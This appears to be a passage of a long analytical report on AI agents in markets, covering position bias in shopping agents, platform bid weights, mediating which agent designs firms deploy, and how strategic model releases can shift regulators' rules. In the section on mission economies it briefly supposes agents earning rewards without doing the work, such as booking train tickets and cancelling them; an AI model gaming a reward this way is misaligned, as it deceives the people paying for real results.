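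This weakens Affonso's policy conclusion that fixing position bias alone would remove nearly 80% of the harm. That conclusion rests on a run with position bias as the only bias, where joint learning reduced surplus by 29.4%, or 79% of the full effect. With position bias off and the other biases on, joint learning still reduced surplus by 13.6%, so removing position bias cut the harm by 63%. Both estimates also compare each market with its own fair version. An agent that stops favouring the top of the list has to judge quality well, or its user may end up worse off.

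The 27% harm in the platform-only market is hard to interpret. Sellers never bid there, so under the payoff formulas the platform earned nothing whatever it did and had nothing to learn from. The harm therefore cannot come from a search for revenue. If the platform had kept ranking by quality in that market, the joint harm would have exceeded the sum of the separate harms by even more. The finding that it exceeds the sum therefore holds, but the exact size of the excess is not informative. The excess also depends on the strength of the biases. When Affonso made them all 1.5 times as strong, the joint harm was smaller than the sum.

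Other checks support the basic mechanism. The excess almost disappeared when the shopper was unbiased. It also persisted under several other learning methods. When consumers overrode half of the agent's choices, surplus still fell by 15.1%.

The most practical test fixed the bid weight and let only the sellers learn. Sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% at every weight from 0 to 0.67, but reduced it by 69.2% at 1.0. A likely reason is that sellers learn to bid similar amounts. Quality decides between equal bids at any weight below 1, but doesn't count at 1.0.

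The 69.2% is larger than the headline 37.1% because it comes from markets that always ranked only by bids, while the platform in the headline experiment could change the weight it gave to bids. When Affonso extended the headline experiment to 100,000 rounds, the weight settled at about 0.73 on average and the harm was 36.7%. If badges and decoys made no difference, a platform would produce roughly that harm by using a weight of 1.0 a little under 60% of the time and lower weights otherwise.

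The 69.2% figure also needs checking. If it is relative to the fair market, surplus fell to about 0.09, which is worse than choosing at random. In that case, the ranking must have favoured the worst sellers, so anyone repeating the work should check how the code orders sellers with equal bids.

### Why competition law may miss this harm

US and EU competition law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and enforcers usually look for communication or other signs of coordination. Sellers that keep prices high together need a way to avoid undercutting one another, which can leave evidence. The platform and sellers in Affonso's market need no agreement, because the platform earns more when bids count and each seller gains from a persuasive description whatever the others do. Selling advertising and improving descriptions are also normally lawful.

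Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the parties are at different levels of the market. The term is loose, since they do not compete with each other. Affonso also says that they do not observe or respond to one another's behaviour, but in the main simulation they do react to recent averages of bids and rewriting. That reaction does not seem to explain the result, because two simpler learning methods that ignore those averages still produced harm of 28% to 30%.

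Laws on how a single dominant firm behaves don't require an agreement, but they cover only firms with enough market power. Affonso suggests making platforms liable for designs that are easy to exploit, testing shopping agents for bias, and requiring disclosure when agents see different information from people. A rule about the ranking itself seems the most direct remedy, because the platform controls the bid weight and a regulator would not have to prove what anyone intended.

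### Deciding how much payment may count

Before selling paid positions, a platform should measure how much a listing's position affects what the agents that use it buy. It can show a small share of them the same listings in random order and record what they buy from each position. It has to report the results by position as well as by product. If it reports them only by product, an agent that always takes the first of two shuffled listings will appear to have no preference, because it will choose each product half the time.

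At the usual statistical standards, about 500 choices between two identical listings are enough to detect an agent that picks the first one 56% of the time. Detecting a small effect like the one in the hotel audit, such as a fall from 20% to 18%, takes about 6,000 recommendations for each place. The platform should analyse each model separately, because an average over many neutral models can hide one with a strong bias. It can express the bias in money by raising the price of the first of two identical products until agents choose it half the time, as Buecheler and colleagues did.

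The bid weight should be much lower than 0.67, even though the simulation found no harm there. At that weight, the worst seller in Affonso's market could overtake the best by making the highest bid while the best seller bid nothing. Buyers were safe on average only because of how the simulated sellers learned to bid. A platform can instead start from the largest quality gap, g, that it is willing to let a payment overturn. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the highest bid adds w to a seller's score, while a quality gap costs it (1 − w)g. The weight therefore has to satisfy

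w ≤ g / (1 + g)

For a quality gap of 0.1, the cap on the weight given to payment is about 0.09. A weight of one third would let a payment overturn a gap of 0.5. The calculation works only if the platform has a measure of quality that sellers cannot easily inflate, such as refund rates or checks on delivered goods.

The platform should also label paid placements in the data that agents read. The text version of ACES gives each product a separate field stating whether it is sponsored, so an agent does not have to recognise a small grey label in a screenshot. But labelling is only a partial remedy, because for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 the penalty for a sponsored tag was far smaller than the advantage of the top row. It would be safer to send paid listings in a separate list and leave the ordinary ranking unchanged. The platform should not sell its endorsement badge, because agents treat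 it as strong evidence of quality.

Developers of shopping agents can protect their users by shuffling the results before the model reads them. Shuffling removes the advantage of paid placement, but it also discards useful information when the ranking is honest.

All these measurements can go out of date when a model changes. While Allouah and colleagues were working, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, and the model's slight bias against the top row became a clear preference for it. This preference then grew between August and late September 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed stable. A platform should therefore repeat the random-order test after each model update and at regular intervals in between, and suspend paid places for any model that has become much easier to sway.

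## Setting rules and payments that change which agents people deploy

How much a paid placement distorts a purchase depends on the model behind the shopper's agent. A platform can accept the models people choose and adjust its fees and rankings to suit, or it can try to influence the choice. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for influencing it. They want intermediaries to act when principals decide which agents to send, whereas most rules for agent markets apply to what agents do once they meet. Their May 2026 revision, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, adds a case built on bargaining between real language models.

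The argument matters only if the best agent for one side depends on what the other side deploys, and there is fair evidence that it does. In the supply-chain bargaining in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, results shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which vendors' models were paired. Switching between one vendor's stronger and weaker models shifted them by about 17 points.

### The game before the agents meet

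In the agent design game, each of n principals picks one agent. Principal i chooses aᵢ from a set Aᵢ of available designs, where a design is a model together with its prompt, tools and any extra training. The choices form a profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The payoff uᵢ(a) is what principal i can expect once all the agents have dealt with one another, minus the cost of the design. A profile a* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every principal i and every alternative aᵢ′,

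uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a*₋ᵢ)

where a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's choices. Welfare is again the sum of the uᵢ. The model folds the agents' bargaining into these payoffs and leaves out how they reach a deal.

In Madmon and Tennenholtz's main example, two firms negotiate a contract through agents. Each firm can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and Firm 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell gives Firm 1's payoff, then Firm 2's.

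| | Firm 1: strong | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 2: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Firm 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Firm 2: strong + tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Firm 2: cheap + tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other firm chooses, Firm 1 earns more with the cheap model, and Firm 2 earns most with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore earn 3.90 each, although both would have earned more with two strong models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23).

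In the formulas behind the table, the tool does damage because it costs Firm 2 about 0.91 and raises the value of the deal by only 0.24. Firm 2 buys it anyway because the tool also moves about 8% of the deal's value from Firm 1's share to Firm 2's. After paying for the tool, Firm 2 is 0.05 better off and Firm 1 is 0.72 worse off.

### Bans and charges

If the platform bans the tool, only the first two rows remain. Both firms choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total of 8.47 is the highest in the table, but Firm 2 gets 0.05 less than it would without a ban. A platform that wants both firms to gain could also ban the cheap models. The firms would then get 3.91 and 4.23, but the total would fall to 8.14.

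A ban works where the platform controls the models, tools or interfaces that agents use, as when a trading venue refuses certain types of order. It works badly if a firm can look up prices on its own computers before its agent logs in. A ban can also keep out tools that create more value than they cost.

Charges and subsidies are more flexible than a ban, which is in effect an extremely large charge. Here a fee of slightly more than 0.05 would make Firm 2 give up the tool, given that Firm 1 uses the cheap model. The platform could also collect, say, 0.10 from Firm 1 and pay it to Firm 2 for giving up the tool. Firm 1 would still be 0.62 ahead, and nobody would lose. Getting both firms to use strong models would cost far more. Firm 1 would need at least 0.93 and Firm 2 at least 0.81 to stay with them, so the platform would pay at least 1.74 for a welfare gain of 0.34.

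A platform can sometimes change people's choices by offering a payment it never has to make. Suppose two firms must each pick a format for their agents' messages. Firm 1 has a powerful model and prefers free language, while Firm 2 pays more to process text and prefers a structured format. If the formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and both firms lose.

| | Firm 2: language | Firm 2: structured |
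|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Firm 1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both outcomes in which the firms choose the same format are equilibria, each with total welfare of 8. In a third equilibrium, each firm chooses at random but picks its preferred format more often. The firms then choose different formats 51% of the time, and expected total welfare falls to about 1.83.

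The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses language when the other does not, which raises that firm's payoff from −2 to 6. Language is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does. Firm 1 gets 5 rather than −2 if Firm 2 chooses language, and 6 rather than 3 if it doesn't. Firm 2 gets 3 rather than −2 if Firm 1 chooses language, and 6 rather than 5 if it doesn't. Both firms choose language, so the platform pays no bonus. The 2025 version offered a bonus of 6 to Firm 1 alone, so Firm 2 had to work out how Firm 1 would respond, which it no longer has to do when both firms are offered the larger bonus.

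The method rests on a theorem that Monderer and Tennenholtz published in 2003, and it is free only for outcomes that are already equilibria. Two strong models are not an equilibrium in the contract example, so the platform would have to pay the 1.74. The promise must also be believable, because firms would ignore a bonus that the platform could not afford, and one careless choice of format would oblige the platform to pay it. The firms have no reason to stage a mismatch to collect the bonus, because they would share 4 instead of 8.

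A platform can use payments only if it can see which designs people deploy and can bill or credit those people. Companies that already meter computing or charge for API calls can do this fairly easily, but an open-source framework usually has nobody who could collect a fee.

### Recommendations and selective disclosure

With the bonus, the firms always use Firm 1's favourite format. A platform can share the benefit more evenly by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to recommend language or the structured format to both firms. Each firm then gets 4 on average, and the total remains 8. If one firm follows the recommendation, the other does too, since ignoring it would give −2 instead of 5 or 3. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

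Recommending a choice to each firm takes the least power of the four tools. The platform needs only a way to communicate with both firms and their trust that the coin is fair. But a recommendation alone can't solve the contract example, because each firm has a choice that is best whatever the other does. Firm 2 would keep the price tool even if the platform advised against it.

The fourth tool, information design, suits a platform that knows something its users don't. Suppose N developers each set how adventurous their travel agent's suggestions should be, and call developer i's setting aᵢ. Travellers' true taste is θ, which the platform can see in its data. The developers know only that θ averages 0 with a variance of 1. Each wants to match it and has the payoff −½(aᵢ − θ)². The platform wants the average setting to follow θ, but it also wants the agents to differ from one another, with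 a weight ρ on variety. Its best policy is to send each developer the recommendation

aᵢ = (1/(2ρ) + 1/(2N))θ + noiseᵢ

with noise that cancels out across the developers. For two developers and ρ = 1, this is 0.75θ plus some noise for one and 0.75θ minus the same noise for the other. If θ is 1, they might receive 1.15 and 0.35. Neither can work out θ from its own number, so following the recommendation is the best that either can do.

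Whether this policy is an improvement depends on whose aims count. It scores 0.56 on the platform's own measure, compared with 0.50 for publishing θ and 0 for staying silent. The developers would prefer publication because it would let them match θ exactly, whereas each can expect a loss of 0.125 under the noisy policy. If welfare means the sum of the principals' payoffs, the platform should publish θ. The case for withholding information depends on a benefit of variety that the developers' payoffs leave out, such as readiness for travellers with unusual tastes. The platform must also commit to its disclosure rule in advance, because developers will ignore the numbers if they suspect the platform is making them up.

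### A case with 13 real models

The revised paper takes its payoffs from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of more than 80,000 games between 13 language models released in 2024 and early 2025. The models divided money, haggled over a product's price, or tried to persuade a buyer of a product's quality. The games came in 1,320 versions that differed in features such as deadlines, what each side knew, and whether the players could send free text.

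In the games about dividing money, two players, Alice and Bob, take turns proposing a split, and in most versions money loses value for at least one of them with each round. In one game over $1,000, Alice's model first proposed that she get $900. Bob's model rejected this and proposed an even split, which Alice's model accepted. The delay cost Alice nothing, but it reduced the value of Bob's $500 to $450.

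No model was best against every opponent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average as Bob. Alice's best choice against it was Mistral Large, which ranked only 11th of 13 in her role overall.

Madmon and Tennenholtz use the average payoffs for each pair of models as the payoff table of an agent design game. They then compare two interventions with an unregulated market.

| Rule | What Alice and Bob deploy | Welfare | Change |
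|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.073 | |
| Gemini models only, without Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.082 | +11.26% |
| Recommendations backed by vouchers | One of five recommended pairs | 0.095 | +29.6% |

The first intervention imitates a platform that offers models from a single provider. It works only if the platform also removes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays on the list, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides choose it, and welfare there is lower than with no rule. This equilibrium is the reason to exclude the model, which Madmon and Tennenholtz describe as outdated. The platform could instead keep the model and promise a bonus that makes the better pair the best choice for both sides. Either way, it has to check every equilibrium that a shorter list leaves, because a restriction that looks harmless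 can lower welfare.

In the second intervention, all 13 models remain available. The platform draws a pair of models at random, recommends one to each side, and gives vouchers, such as computing credits, for some pairs if both sides comply. It recommends one pair 65% of the time and another 26%, with three more sharing the rest. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints, finds these probabilities and the vouchers. It maximises total payoffs minus the cost of vouchers, provided that nobody gains by ignoring the advice. For Alice, this means that for every recommended model i and alternative i′,

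Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢ′ⱼ) + Σⱼ tᵢⱼ ≥ 0

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of recommending i to Alice and j to Bob, Aᵢⱼ is her payoff from that pair, and tᵢⱼ is her expected voucher. Bob has a matching condition. The vouchers cost 0.0073, about 10% of welfare in the unregulated market. The 29.6% leaves this cost out, which is reasonable if vouchers merely move money from the platform to its users. If the cost is deducted, the gain is about 20%.

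The percentages make the gains look larger than they are. GLEE reports payoffs relative to the mean outcome, so 0.073 appears to be the amount above average, not everything the players earned. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50 in one bargaining market from the same data, a total of 0.99 out of a possible 1. Players dividing a fixed sum can raise their total only by agreeing sooner or more often, so there is little room for improvement. If 0.073 is the amount above average, the vouchers added about 2 cents for every dollar being divided, and the Gemini rule added less than 1 cent.

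Gains this small are hard to tell from noise. Each pair of models played only about 200 bargaining games, spread over 384 versions of the game. Even averaged over all opponents, GLEE's estimate of how a model affects Alice's payoff has a margin of error of about 0.7 cents per dollar. The linear program also favours the pairs with the highest measured totals, so luck probably inflates its result, much as it inflated the best of many private scores on Chatbot Arena.

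GLEE also allows a rough comparison with rules for the bargaining itself. The players' total was 6.5 cents per dollar higher under the best combination of deadline, information and messaging rules than under the worst, a difference about three times the gain from vouchers. In haggling over a price, which is measured by how often sensible trades occur, the gap was 19 percentage points. In this dataset, the older approach of changing how agents deal with one another looks at least as promising as changing which agents people send, though a platform can't always set a deadline or reveal what the parties know. It can also use both kinds of rule.

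### What principals and platforms can observe

The theory assumes that principals know the payoffs from each design. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when principals have to learn those payoffs. They ran ten open models through five classic games. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most in a game between competing producers but came second to last in Chicken, where each side can dare or back down. Different sizes of the same model also behaved very differently. The 8B version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

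Each match had to be repeated about 150 times before further repetitions stopped revealing more differences between models. A further test compared methods that chose a model each round without seeing the opponent's model. A simple trial-and-error learner did better than more elaborate methods but worse than always using the best single model. An ordinary firm may therefore never find the equilibrium that a platform has planned around. Publishing reliable results for each pair of models might help such a firm more than a subtle scheme of partial disclosure.

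Platforms have the opposite problem, because a principal can say that it runs one model and deploy another. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, show how a client can influence a hidden choice by paying for results. An operator receives a share α of the value it produces and secretly picks a model and a number of tokens, the small units of text that it pays to process. The quality of the result is

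q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where x is the number of tokens, M is the best quality the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs c, running the model pays only when α exceeds τ = c/(Mk). With the best number of tokens, the operator earns M(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cheap model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, and the strong one has M = 90 and τ = 0.09. The operator's choice then changes abruptly as its share rises.

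| Operator's share | Model it chooses | Quality | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48 | 38 |
| 41% | Cheap | 54 | 32 |
| 42% | Strong | 71 | 41 |

A client who raises the share from 20% to 41% pays much more for slightly better work. Raising it to 42% makes the operator switch models and leaves the client better off than at 20%. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formula to pairs of open models on mathematics and general-knowledge tests. When simple learning programs played the client and the operator, they settled on contracts close to the predicted ones.

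Paying for results suits tasks whose quality the client can measure. It would not eliminate the price tool in the contract example, because the tool gets Firm 2 a better result. The tool harms Firm 1, so the platform would still need to detect it or charge for its effects.

### Objections to steering the choice

Some economists would leave principals to learn from their mistakes, since a clumsy rule can suppress useful experiments. Madmon and Tennenholtz sensibly accept that mediation is sometimes unnecessary or harmful. They call for methods to detect when a market needs it, but don't supply any. Their examples suggest a first test: who loses from a bad choice? A firm will drop an agent that loses it money, but Firm 2 has no reason to drop a tool that costs Firm 1 0.72, however long the market runs. The choice of message format is an intermediate case, because the firms may settle on a common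 format by themselves and need at most light intervention.

Others object that mediation makes some people worse off, as the ban does to Firm 2. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that designers can require that nobody loses, penalise large losses, or add affected outsiders to the model as players. Ensuring that nobody loses is easy in the contract example, because Firm 1 gains enough to compensate Firm 2 many times over. With outsiders included, the ban could reduce total welfare. If the 0.91 that Firm 2 spends on the tool were pure profit for the tool's maker, total welfare would be 8.71 with the tool and 8.47 without it.

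*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a mediator that players can let decide for them. It tries to improve results for those who delegate without making any of them worse off. Earlier mediators mostly used the delegating players to punish those who stayed out, which tends to hurt everyone. The Pareto mediator greatly increased welfare in experiments, including a restaurant recommendation game. To apply this to agent design, principals would have to let the platform choose their models, and many would refuse.

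A market can be unfair even if every agent in it is required to be fair. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (Tennenholtz and Madmon, 2026) describes research on lenders that each passed a standard fairness test while the market as a whole failed it. Suppose two lenders each approve 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, the lenders make unrelated mistakes, so 96% of these applicants get at least one offer. In the second, they reject the same people, so only 80% do. Checking one lender at a time would miss this gap, so a platform has to measure fairness across the whole market.

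Madmon and Tennenholtz do not answer the objection that a mediator may serve itself. They ask for transparent, understandable mechanisms, which would help outsiders notice a problem. But the linear program works just as well if a platform maximizes its own commission instead of welfare, so the method does not prevent a platform from pursuing its own profit.

They treat poor information as a topic for research and point to existing theory on mechanisms that tolerate uncertainty. Poor information seems the most serious objection in practice. The contract ban helps only because the tool costs more than it adds, and a platform that misjudged either amount could ban something useful. The voucher scheme pays people just enough to follow the advice, so a small error in the payoffs could lead some to ignore it. A rule that was right when the platform chose it can also become wrong when a new model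 is released.

A platform with doubtful data should therefore prefer measures that do less harm if they turn out to be wrong. People can ignore a bad recommendation, and the platform can lower a fee that is too high. A ban is riskier because it also stops the platform from collecting evidence. Once nobody uses the price tool, the platform can't see whether a newer version has become worth allowing.

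### Auctions and missions

An auction avoids part of the information problem, because the bids reveal how much each principal wants something. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and give every user the same budget of a special currency, so nobody can win just by being richer, as they could in an auction for dollars. Suppose two travellers have 100 credits each, and one traveller's agent wins a sea-view room for 60. The other traveller could have had the room by bidding more. If his agent judged his wishes correctly, he prefers keeping his 100 credits to having the room and 40 credits. The result then passes Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's purchases and remaining money to their own.

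Tomašev and colleagues concede that even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid more cleverly, so principals still have a reason to buy the strongest agent they can afford. Principals therefore still play the agent design game when the auction is for rooms. The proposal affects that game more directly when it auctions computing power, data and specialised tools, because equal credits then limit how far a rich user can out-equip a poor one. That works only if the platform controls these resources and users can't buy more elsewhere. The platform must also stop people from claiming several budgets through false identities, and make some other arrangement for people who have no agent.

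A "mission economy" rewards agents for progress towards a public goal. For instance, a seaside town that wants less traffic could pay credits to AI travel agents that book train tickets. Like a voucher, the payment changes which agents are worth deploying, but it serves the town's goal, which may differ from what travellers and hotels want. Tomašev and colleagues conjecture, without experimental evidence, that agents may be easier to coordinate than people because software can enforce and check the terms.

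They also acknowledge that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many areas where people have proposed them. Critics say these policies treat contested goals as settled, rely too much on top-down control, involve too narrow a range of people, favour chosen industries and cause unforeseen harm. Using agents adds the risk that they will earn the reward without doing the work, for example by booking train tickets and cancelling them later. The town could reduce that risk by paying only for visits completed without a car. It would then not have to choose in advance between trains, buses and bicycles.

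## Revising market rules when new models are released

A regulator chooses market rules for the models that people can use at the time. When developers release new models, the rules may no longer suit the agents that people deploy, so the regulator may recalculate them after each release. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) show in *The Poisoned Apple Effect* that someone who expects this recalculation can profit from releasing a model that nobody goes on to use.

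### How an unused model moves money

In the model, published in January and revised in August, two principals, Alice and Bob, play an agent design game in which each chooses a language model to bargain for them. Before they choose, a regulator sets what the sides know about each other, whether agents can send messages with their offers, and how many rounds they have. In the games about dividing money, this gives eight possible sets of rules. The regulator works out which models Alice and Bob would choose in equilibrium under each set, then picks the set with the best result for either efficiency or fairness. The payoffs come from GLEE, the dataset of games between 13 models.

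Efficiency here is the total the two sides receive after the cost of delay. Fairness depends on p, the share that Alice gets in the agreed split:

fairness = 1 − 4(p − 0.5)²

An even split scores 1, a 55:45 split scores 0.99 and a 60:40 split scores 0.96.

In the main example, the regulator wants fairness, and Alice and Bob can choose from four models. Alice then releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both can use. Payoffs are shares of the sum being divided.

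| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice gets | Bob gets | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After it, old rules** | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After it, new rules** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore adopts the best alternative, which scores 0.990. The only change in the August version is that each side now learns how quickly the other loses money by waiting. Under the new rules, neither side wants Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Alice is 0.03 better off than before the release and Bob is 0.04 worse off.

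The unused model matters because Alice would use it again if the regulator restored the old rules, so the regulator keeps the new rules for as long as the model is available. If the model disappeared, the regulator could restore the old rules and Bob would get his 0.50 back. Records of which models people deploy would not show the model's effect on the rules.

The regulator makes no mistake at any step. Once the model is out, changing the rules raises Bob's payoff from 0.40 to 0.46. The release lowers his payoff, and the new rules recover only part of the loss.

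### How often it happens

Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 comparisons, each starting with some of the 13 models and adding another. They looked for cases in which the release made one side better off and the other worse off. In up to about three in ten of these cases, depending on the game and the regulator's aim, the rules changed and nobody used the new model. The share of all releases is lower, since not every release helped one side and hurt the other.

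After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best available. A regulator that reviewed its rules would have had no reason to change them after the other releases.

New models often improved results when the regulator wanted efficiency, but frequently made them worse when it wanted fairness. Results tended to improve when at least one side adopted the new model and to get worse when neither did. Shapira and colleagues point out that these effects can give regulators a reason to develop and release models themselves.

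The comparisons measure the opportunity to profit from releasing a model, not the intent to do so, because the researchers added models mechanically. A strategic principal would pick the most rewarding model, which could make the effect more common. But real models are expensive to develop, and developers usually release them for reasons unrelated to one market's rules.

### Why the power to ban can backfire

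In the example, banning Gemini 1.5 Pro would restore the original result exactly. But in bargaining under the fairness aim, letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common, raising its rate from 25.0% to 40.6%.

Suppose, for example, that one set of rules scores 0.99 for fairness if neither model X nor model Y is available, and 0.95 otherwise. A second set always scores 0.97. At first, only X is available.

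- A regulator that cannot ban anything uses the second set. When Y arrives, nothing changes.
- A regulator with one ban removes X and uses the first set. When Y arrives, it cannot remove both, so it moves to the second set. That can shift money between Alice and Bob even if neither of them uses Y.
- A regulator with two bans removes both models and keeps the first set.

The simulations generally show a similar pattern. The rate rises with the first few bans, then falls once the regulator can remove the newcomer along with every other model it wants to exclude. At the extreme, the regulator leaves only one model, so the principals have no choice to make.

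The power to ban can raise the rate without making the market less fair. In the invented case, the regulator with one ban scores 0.99 before the release and 0.97 after it, while the regulator without a ban scores 0.97 throughout. An optional power can never lower the regulator's best score. But it lets the regulator build a better arrangement that a later release can upset, and the principal who then loses may have planned around it.

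### How far the results reach

The model has two players, but a marketplace may have thousands, and a single principal could not then expect a release to change the rules in its favour as neatly as in the model. The model's regulator knows every payoff, calculates every equilibrium and picks new rules after each release, whereas real regulators know less and move more slowly. If a set of rules has several equilibria, the simulation averages them, although a real market would settle on one.

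The 13 models are no longer current. They can form a starting set of at least two models plus a newcomer in 53,079 ways, so the comparisons overlap heavily and provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Each pair of models played only about 25 bargaining games under each set of rules. A fairness gap of 0.014 could easily be noise, but the simulated regulator acts on every such gap.

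The January version's formula also doesn't account for its example. It estimates a payoff by adding one number for the rules to another for the pair of models, so a change of rules would raise or lower all of Alice's options equally and never make her switch models. She does switch in the example, so the calculation must include something the formula leaves out. The new rules in the January version also ban messages, which those in the other version do not. The example is therefore a better guide to how the effect works than to which rule a regulator should worry about.

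Newer models react differently to the same rule, so a rule's effect can change when new models are released. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that when two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, buyers got 41.9% of the gains if the agents could send messages and 51.3% if they could only send numbers. The same restriction shifted gains towards sellers when the agents ran on Google's mid-tier and top models.

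There is no evidence yet from a live market on revising rules when new models are released. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Deal, where employees' agents traded real belongings. The average price was $24.18 when the stronger model sold to the weaker one, and $18.63 when both agents used the stronger model. But the rules stayed the same throughout, and there was no regulator to influence.

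### Would a steadier regulator escape the effect?

A regulator could promise never to change its rules, so that nobody gains by provoking a change. This promise would not protect Bob in the example. Alice gets 0.51 with the new model under the old rules, which is more than her original 0.49, so she still releases it and Bob is left with 0.40. The promise would stop her only if the release cost her between 0.02 and 0.03. It would work better where the releaser gains only from the rule change, but the overall rates do not show how common such cases are.

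Tolerating small losses has a similar weakness. A regulator that ignored any improvement in fairness below 0.02 would keep the old rules, which again leaves Bob with 0.40. The fairness formula makes large losses look small because it squares the distance from an even split. In the January version, all eight sets of rules scored between 0.962 and 1.000 before the release. The formula also does not measure waste. With the old rules and the new model, the two sides together receive 0.08 less than before the release, and a negotiation that ends without a deal counts as perfectly fair. A regulator that tolerates small losses should define them by what each side receives.

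Nobody seems to have tested a committed or tolerant regulator across all the comparisons, but related work is relevant to choosing between them. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show that the order of moves depends on who adapts faster. If a platform updates its rules faster than its users adapt, the users can plan around its response. They cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together until the app raised fares, then logged back on. A platform that updates more slowly than its users takes the lead. Slower updates are not always better, though, because in one standard prediction problem both sides did better when the platform reacted to its users.

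Frequent revision can also achieve little. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated 80 firms that learned how close to a legal limit they could profitably operate. Periodic updates reduced consumer harm only from 0.202 to 0.194. A regulator that learned by trial and error reduced it to 0.183, but changed its rules nearly 13 times as much. Among the regulators that revised their rules, harm was lowest, at 0.177, under one that randomised audits and intervened when signs of harm appeared, without a larger audit budget. Most of the benefit came from these interventions, since harm rose to 0.197 without them. The firms were simple learning programs and no new technology appeared, so the result supports monitoring outcomes but does not directly test the Poisoned Apple effect.

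A regulator can also commit in advance to how it will respond, rather than to a fixed rule. In the money laundering model in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), criminals learn to evade fixed thresholds, but a commitment to act on early warning signs deters them.

Regulators could limit how quickly a new model spreads. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that may turn out to be harmful and that nobody can scale back. They prove that a cap on its growth, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would always have reason to carry through.

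The theorem does not cover bargaining rules, but its idea applies to the example. Suppose Alice and Bob represent many pairs of traders, and agents can use Gemini 1.5 Pro in at most 5% of deals. If the other deals stay the same, Bob's average under the old rules is 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.495. Average fairness is about 0.999, so the regulator has no reason to change the rules. The same is true for any cap up to about 41%.

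Some rules also depend less on knowing every option in advance. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll about a client who knows only some of the methods a contractor could use. The client gets the best worst-case result by paying the contractor a fixed share of the proceeds. Suppose an agent's operator receives half of what it saves a client, and its current method saves $100 but costs $20 to run. The operator earns $30 after costs and the client keeps $50. If a method that is free to run appears, the operator will switch to it only if it saves at least $60, so the client keeps at least $30. If the contract instead paid a flat $50 for any saving of $50 or more, the operator could switch to a free method that saves exactly $50, and the client would keep nothing.

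A fixed share guarantees the client a minimum payoff, but the client can still lose when the contractor gains, as in the example, where the client's payoff can fall from $50 to $30. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that any unknown action that benefits the contractor also benefits the client. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, proves that fixed shares remain optimal in every period as new methods appear, although the best size of the share can change. These results concern one client and one contractor at a time. They don't guarantee Bob a minimum payoff, because a new model can help Alice by hurting him.

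Rule-makers also need to test rules that seem robust on real agents. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that formal matching procedures generally gave more stable and efficient results than free negotiation. But agents did not always report more honestly under one procedure that makes honesty the best strategy, whatever others do, than under another without that guarantee.

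### A procedure for reviewing the rules

A review should start when a model becomes available to agents in the market, even if nobody has adopted it yet. New prompts can matter as much as new models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience assigned to agents in their prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how buyers and sellers divided the gains. A regulator cannot recalculate its rules for every prompt, so it should also start a review when the division of gains or the share of failed deals moves outside its normal range.

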